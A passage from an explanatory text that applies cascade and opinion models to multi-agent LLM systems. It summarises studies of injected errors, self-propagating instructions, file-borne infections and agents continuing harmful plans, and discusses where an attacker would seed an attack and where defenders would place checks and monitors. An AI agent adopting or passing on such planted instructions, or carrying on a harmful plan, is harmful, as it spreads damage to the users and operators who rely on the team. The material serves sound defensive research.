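The Chinese villages provide a more direct test of a ranking of seeding strategies. When Chin and colleagues simulated diffusion on these networks, nomination generally did better than random seeding, and variations that included IC gave similar results. In the estimate from real insurance purchases, nomination did worse than random seeding (p = 0.10). This result is too weak to refute the simulated ranking, but it means that agreement among simulations is not enough reason to trust it.

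None of the trials described here compared IC-optimized seeds with random ones. The HIV trial came closest, but its comparison groups had either popular leaders or no leaders. Even with a perfect ranking, a planner could not judge whether a campaign is worth its cost without knowing how many people it will reach.

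## Cascades among AI agents: where an attacker would start and where a defender would act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. When agents work together, each reads what others have written, so an error or a malicious instruction can spread. Each agent is a node in the network, with an edge from u to v if v reads u's messages or files, and v becomes active when it adopts the error. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count a false claim as adopted only if the agent's output asserts it or depends on it, and not if the output mentions the claim to reject it.

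The running example could be a small team of this kind. Agent *a* reads documents from outside and passes them to *b* and *c*, which analyse them separately. Agent *d* combines their reports, and *e* publishes the result after also reading data from *f*.

### An independent cascade model fitted to small teams

Xie and colleagues start from IC but change two of its rules. An active agent tries to activate its neighbours again in every round, and active agents can recover. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i is active in round t, then

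sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ (1 − β · sⱼ(t))], with the product taken over all agents j whose output i reads.

Here β is the probability that one attempt succeeds, and δ is the probability that an active agent recovers in a given round. The expression in square brackets is the IC formula for the probability of at least one success. It treats the neighbours' states as independent, which is only an approximation when they share a source, as *b* and *c* do.

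To test the model, Xie and colleagues ran five-agent teams for five rounds, 20 times in each of four layouts. They tracked the spread of a meaningless codeword, counting an agent as active once its output contained the word. They then fitted β and δ to the average share of active agents over time.

| Layout | β | δ | Active after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
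| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| All agents linked | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves typically missed the observed share by 3 to 7 percentage points. This is weak support for the model, because each fit adjusts two numbers to match only four points on a curve. On records of actual attacks in six software frameworks for agent teams, the typical error rose to about 17 percentage points.

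The fitted β also changes with the layout, so a probability measured in one team may not hold in another. An agent with one active neighbour adopts the codeword with probability 0.92 in the chain but only 0.37 in the fully linked team. In the fully linked team, the probability rises to 0.84 when all four neighbours are active. One possible reason is that agents divide their attention among the messages they read, much as the weights into a node under LT cannot total more than 1.

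Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for early growth, βλ₁ > δ, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the network. A one-way chain has λ₁ = 0, so the condition predicts no growth there, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. They describe the condition as a heuristic rather than a calibrated measure of risk.

### Errors that start at a hub or a leaf

If attempts repeat and no node recovers, a cascade eventually activates every node that its seeds can reach. In the running example, a cascade from *a* would end with five active nodes instead of an average of 2.66. If every agent in a team can reach every other, any seed eventually activates the whole team, so the choice of seed affects only how fast the cascade spreads. In the fitted star model, an error that starts at the hub takes an average of 1.5 rounds to reach a given worker, while one that starts at another worker takes three.

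Seed choice still matters if the team finishes its job before the cascade ends. Repeated attempts give each edge a random delay, and the number of agents reached by a deadline is still submodular, so greedy selection keeps its approximation guarantee.

Under the fitted star model, an error that starts at a worker should reach about 97% of the team within five rounds. Xie and colleagues found much less spread from a worker in a separate test of two frameworks with a star layout, LangGraph and CrewAI. An error planted at a worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, while one planted at the hub reached 100% in both.

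Workers may accept a supervisor's instructions much more readily than a supervisor accepts a worker's report. Standard IC can represent this because each edge has its own probability, but a model with one β for all edges cannot. A supervisor who has rejected a claim once may also keep rejecting it. Later attempts would then add little, and IC's single attempt per edge would describe the process better than repeated attempts.

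Factors other than layout also affect whether an attack succeeds. LangGraph and CrewAI both use a star layout, but in the records of actual attacks, the attack succeeded almost every time in LangGraph and only 42% of the time in CrewAI.

### Infection from one meeting to the next

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on. In teams of six coding agents, they compared a layout where the first infected agent could message everyone with one where it could message only a single colleague, who could message the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the idea in the second layout, because the spread usually failed at the second hop. This may be partly because the researchers had developed the ideas in the first layout.

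In another experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged a few messages and then lost their conversation history, keeping only their files. The first infected agent infected 61% of the agents it met. Of the agents infected later, 88% had saved the idea in a file that loads into their instructions at the start of every session, and they infected 55% of the agents they met. The others had saved it elsewhere and infected 17%. The average for all agents infected later was about 50%, and the rate stayed roughly constant from hop to hop after a small initial drop. At that rate, the number of infected agents grows if each one meets more than two uninfected agents.

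Susceptibility varied greatly between models, and more capable models were not reliably less susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in these meetings, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. The same methods produced no lasting spread on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts to spread ideas but no evidence that any were very successful.

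### Spread through shared files

Agents can infect one another without exchanging messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates personal assistants whose users ask them to read and write ordinary documents. An assistant that reads an infected file may store the malicious instruction in its memory and later copy it into a new file for someone else. The smaller simulations started with 3 to 12 assistants and one infected file, and the larger ones with 30 assistants and three infected files given to assistants at random.

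| Model | Infected, smaller networks | Infected, larger networks | Chance of continuing after each hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% | 98% |

Most assistants that read an infected file adopted its instruction, from 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Uninfected assistants rarely opened such files, which limited the spread.

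A file remains infectious long after its author has finished the task. In one run, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps and, counting later hops, accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory therefore brings only temporary recovery while infected files remain in use. These files are better treated as separate nodes that stay active until someone removes them.

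### Cascades that nobody starts on purpose

An agent may also adopt an unsafe plan by itself. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes what follows as an epidemic, in which other agents continue the plan until they correct themselves or an operator stops them. Even rare deviations can start one. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, there is a 99% chance of at least one deviation in 50,000 independent decisions.

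Whether a deviation spreads depends on its reproduction number. In the simplest version, this is the number of agents that receive work from an affected agent before it recovers, multiplied by the probability that each of them adopts the deviation. If this number is below 1, cascades stay small on average.

Wu and colleagues tested susceptibility on 20 tasks with four model configurations. Agents took a harmful action in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks where they took over work with a harmful plan already under way. These rates are not transmission probabilities, because an agent that acts on a plan may not pass it on. The experiment also did not demonstrate a cascade over several hops.

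### A rival model based on opinions

Agents that discuss a question may shift their views gradually instead of switching from inactive to active. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use a model from sociology in which each agent averages its neighbours' opinions but stays partly attached to its own initial view xᵢ. If bᵢ(t) is how strongly agent i favours an answer in round t, then

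bᵢ(t + 1) = γ · xᵢ + (1 − γ) · [α · bᵢ(t) + (1 − α) · Σ wᵢⱼ · bⱼ(t)], with the sum taken over i's neighbours j.

The weight wᵢⱼ is the trust that i places in j, γ measures stubbornness, and α measures how slowly the agent revises its current opinion. An attacker has γ = 1 and never changes its opinion.

Abedini and colleagues fitted this model to ten-round discussions of multiple-choice questions by teams built on six language models. It explained 85–98% of the variation in opinions. When they fitted it to the earlier rounds only, it explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three. That is stronger evidence than Xie and colleagues have for their IC-derived model, but Xie and colleagues studied agents repeating a codeword, which is closer to activation, while Abedini and colleagues studied agents settling on an answer, which is closer to averaging.

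In both models, an attacker is most dangerous at the hub. Abedini and colleagues give formulas for the attacker's share of influence on the average final opinion. In a team of six agents who give half the weight to their own initial views and trust each neighbour equally, that share is 58% from the hub of a star, 31% in a fully linked team and 23% from a leaf. In the experiments, an attacker at the hub turned 65% of initially correct agents, compared with 33% in fully linked teams and 24% from a leaf. Adding agents dilutes the attacker's influence in a fully linked team or from a leaf, but at the hub it never falls below the weight that agents give their peers.

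Greedy seed selection keeps its guarantee in this model if the attacker wants to move the average opinion. An agent's final opinion comes partly from its own initial view and partly from its neighbours' opinions, which we can trace back in the same way. We can draw these traces as random paths in advance, and each path ends at someone's initial view unless it meets an attacker first. A set of attackers changes exactly the paths that reach one of them. This is the same coverage structure as in a live-edge graph, so adding attackers has diminishing returns. The diminishing returns can disappear, however, if agents act only once their opinion passes a fixed level.

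### Agents that fail together

Agents built on the same model and given the same instructions will often accept or reject the same claim, which violates IC's assumption that edges are independent. Wu and colleagues point out that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. Expected spread remains submodular despite this correlation, because the proof works for any distribution of live-edge graphs that does not depend on the seeds.

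The size and risk of cascades do change. Suppose that with probability 1/2 all six edges of the running example work, and otherwise they all fail.

| Cascade from *a* | Independent edges | Edges that work or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread | 2.66 | 3 |
| Chance that only *a* is active | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that *a* to *e* are all active | 9% | 50% |

Greedy still picks *a* and then *f*, but the chance of the worst outcome is more than five times as high. Shared failures along a single route make the cascade more likely to reach the end. Between parallel routes they have the opposite effect, because the second route tends to fail whenever the first does.

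The effect along a route is largest in long chains. If each of ten hops succeeds independently with probability 50%, the cascade reaches the end 0.1% of the time. Suppose instead that the agents share a model that is equally likely to be susceptible or resistant, and that each hop succeeds with probability 90% if the model is susceptible and 10% if it is resistant. The average success rate per hop is still 50%, but the cascade reaches the end 17% of the time. A defender who knows only that average could greatly underestimate the risk of a long cascade.

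### Agents that need reinforcement

Submodularity would fail if agents adopted a claim only after several other agents endorsed it. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found that an agent's probability of adopting a claim follows an S-shaped curve as endorsements increase, with the first endorsements adding little and later ones adding more. Claims also spread further on clustered networks than on random ones, and a consensus was much harder to remove than to establish.

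The curve's position depended on how plausible the claim was, how reliable its source was and how readily the agent changed its mind. A claim that needs only one endorsement may therefore spread through a team roughly as IC predicts, while a less plausible claim may need more than one endorsement to spread through the same team.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) also found that content matters in networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a post. On random networks, most posts needed fewer seeds to reach half of the agents when the network had more links, but one post about gun rights needed about 3% of agents as seeds on a sparse network and 6% on a denser one.

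A defender might introduce reinforcement deliberately by requiring two colleagues to confirm a claim before an agent accepts it. In the running example, if *d* accepts a claim only when both *b* and *c* pass it on, the spread from *b* falls from 1.75 to 1. The spread from *a* falls less sharply, from 2.66 to 2.09, because *b* and *c* may both receive the claim from *a* and pass it on to *d*. The rule works much better if the confirmations come from independent sources.

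### Where an attacker would start

The hub is usually the best seed when attempts often fail or the team has little time. In the simulations with shared files, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run.

The results on random seeding suggest that choosing seeds carefully adds little when a cascade spreads easily. Three randomly placed files infected 90–100% of the 30 assistants that used GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so perfect placement could have added at most ten percentage points.

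An attacker with several seeds also has to decide how far apart to place them. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) puts one persuader at the most-followed agent and, in some runs, a second relatively far from the first. Spacing the seeds out makes sense if returns diminish, but if agents need reinforcement, two seeds with many readers in common could do better.

The attacker can often reach only agents that deal with the outside world. If those are *b* and *f* in the running example, the best single seed is *b*, with a spread of 1.75. Keeping *a* away from untrusted documents would therefore limit the damage even if the attacker knew the whole network.

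### Where a defender would act

Hubs spread errors most effectively, so they are also natural places to defend. Xie and colleagues tested a program that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with a record of confirmed claims, and sends back any that contradict it. The fastest version labels uncertain claims and lets them through. A second version looks for outside evidence on uncertain claims from hubs, and the strictest does so for every agent. The table compares the three versions with asking agents to review their own work. Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes.

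| Defence | Usable results without the error | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fast checks | 88% | 21,227 |
| Fast checks, with full checks at hubs | 91% | 30,844 |
| Full checks for every agent | 93% | 57,610 |

Fully checking only the hubs was nearly as effective as fully checking every agent and used about half the tokens. In LangGraph, even the fast checks reduced the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of active agents from 80% to 18%.

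The running example shows why a few well-placed checks can be enough. Suppose that checking a message similarly reduces its chance of passing on an error, from 1/2 to 1/12. If the error starts at *a* and no messages are checked, an average of 1.66 other agents become active. Checking every message lowers this to 0.18, and checking only those on the two edges that leave *a* lowers it to 0.29. But checking *a*'s messages does nothing about an error that starts at *b*, so a defender who cannot tell where the attack will begin may need to vary the checks at random.

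Checking *b* alone has a similar weakness, because it leaves the parallel route through *c* open. Cutting links may not help if agents send more messages over the remaining ones. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) shows that the condition for spread does not depend on the number of links when each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among them. Removing links can also make the team less reliable, because agents have fewer independent answers to compare.

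Defences that interrupt the agents' work can block an error but also prevent a usable result. Xie and colleagues also tested one guard that evaluates whole messages and another that restricts which agent may act next. These kept the error out of the final result in 79% and 76% of runs, respectively, but only 11% and 16% of runs produced a usable result without the error. Removing the hub of a star network would be the extreme case, since the workers could no longer communicate.

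A warning is a much easier way to harden agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions, which made them almost totally immune, even to ideas designed to overcome the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to delete the idea, much like a protective cascade that can recover nodes it has lost. If agents share the same instructions, one warning can protect all of them, but it may also fail for all of them at once. Mixing different models reduces that risk.

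Making agents more stubborn also protects them, but Abedini and colleagues warn that stubborn agents find it harder to reach a legitimate consensus. They therefore tested each agent on practice questions and gave the other agents a trust score for it based on its accuracy. For Qwen3-235B, this cut the attacker's success rate from 22% to 3%, but the rate rose to 61% when the attacker answered the practice questions correctly and then turned malicious. Continuing to test agents on randomly chosen questions lowered it to 8%. For GPT-5 mini, however, the attacker succeeded more often with this continued testing than with no trust scores.

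Monitoring can show where to intervene once a cascade has begun. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly each agent influences the others through messages, memory, tools and actions. The system raises an alarm when this influence grows and becomes more tightly linked across the team. It also identifies the cascade's origin, the agents that amplify it and those that carry it between parts of the network. By then, isolating the origin may achieve little, because other agents may already be spreading the error.

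Detecting an error is useful only if something stops the messages that spread it. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but turned off blocking and correction, only 3% of final results were free of the error, compared with 2% with no defence.

When an attack spreads through shared files, the defender can screen what assistants save to memory. An ordinary classifier in *Share-Borne AI Virus* caught every infected memory written by the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones that resembled instructions. Starting with the most widely shared files would cover much of the spread with less screening.

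All these measures depend on knowing which agents can reach one another, and the official layout may leave out some edges. Wu and colleagues found that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data under the default settings of a tool for coding agents. Disabling the receiving environment's network access closed that route, and the environment could still run its own commands.
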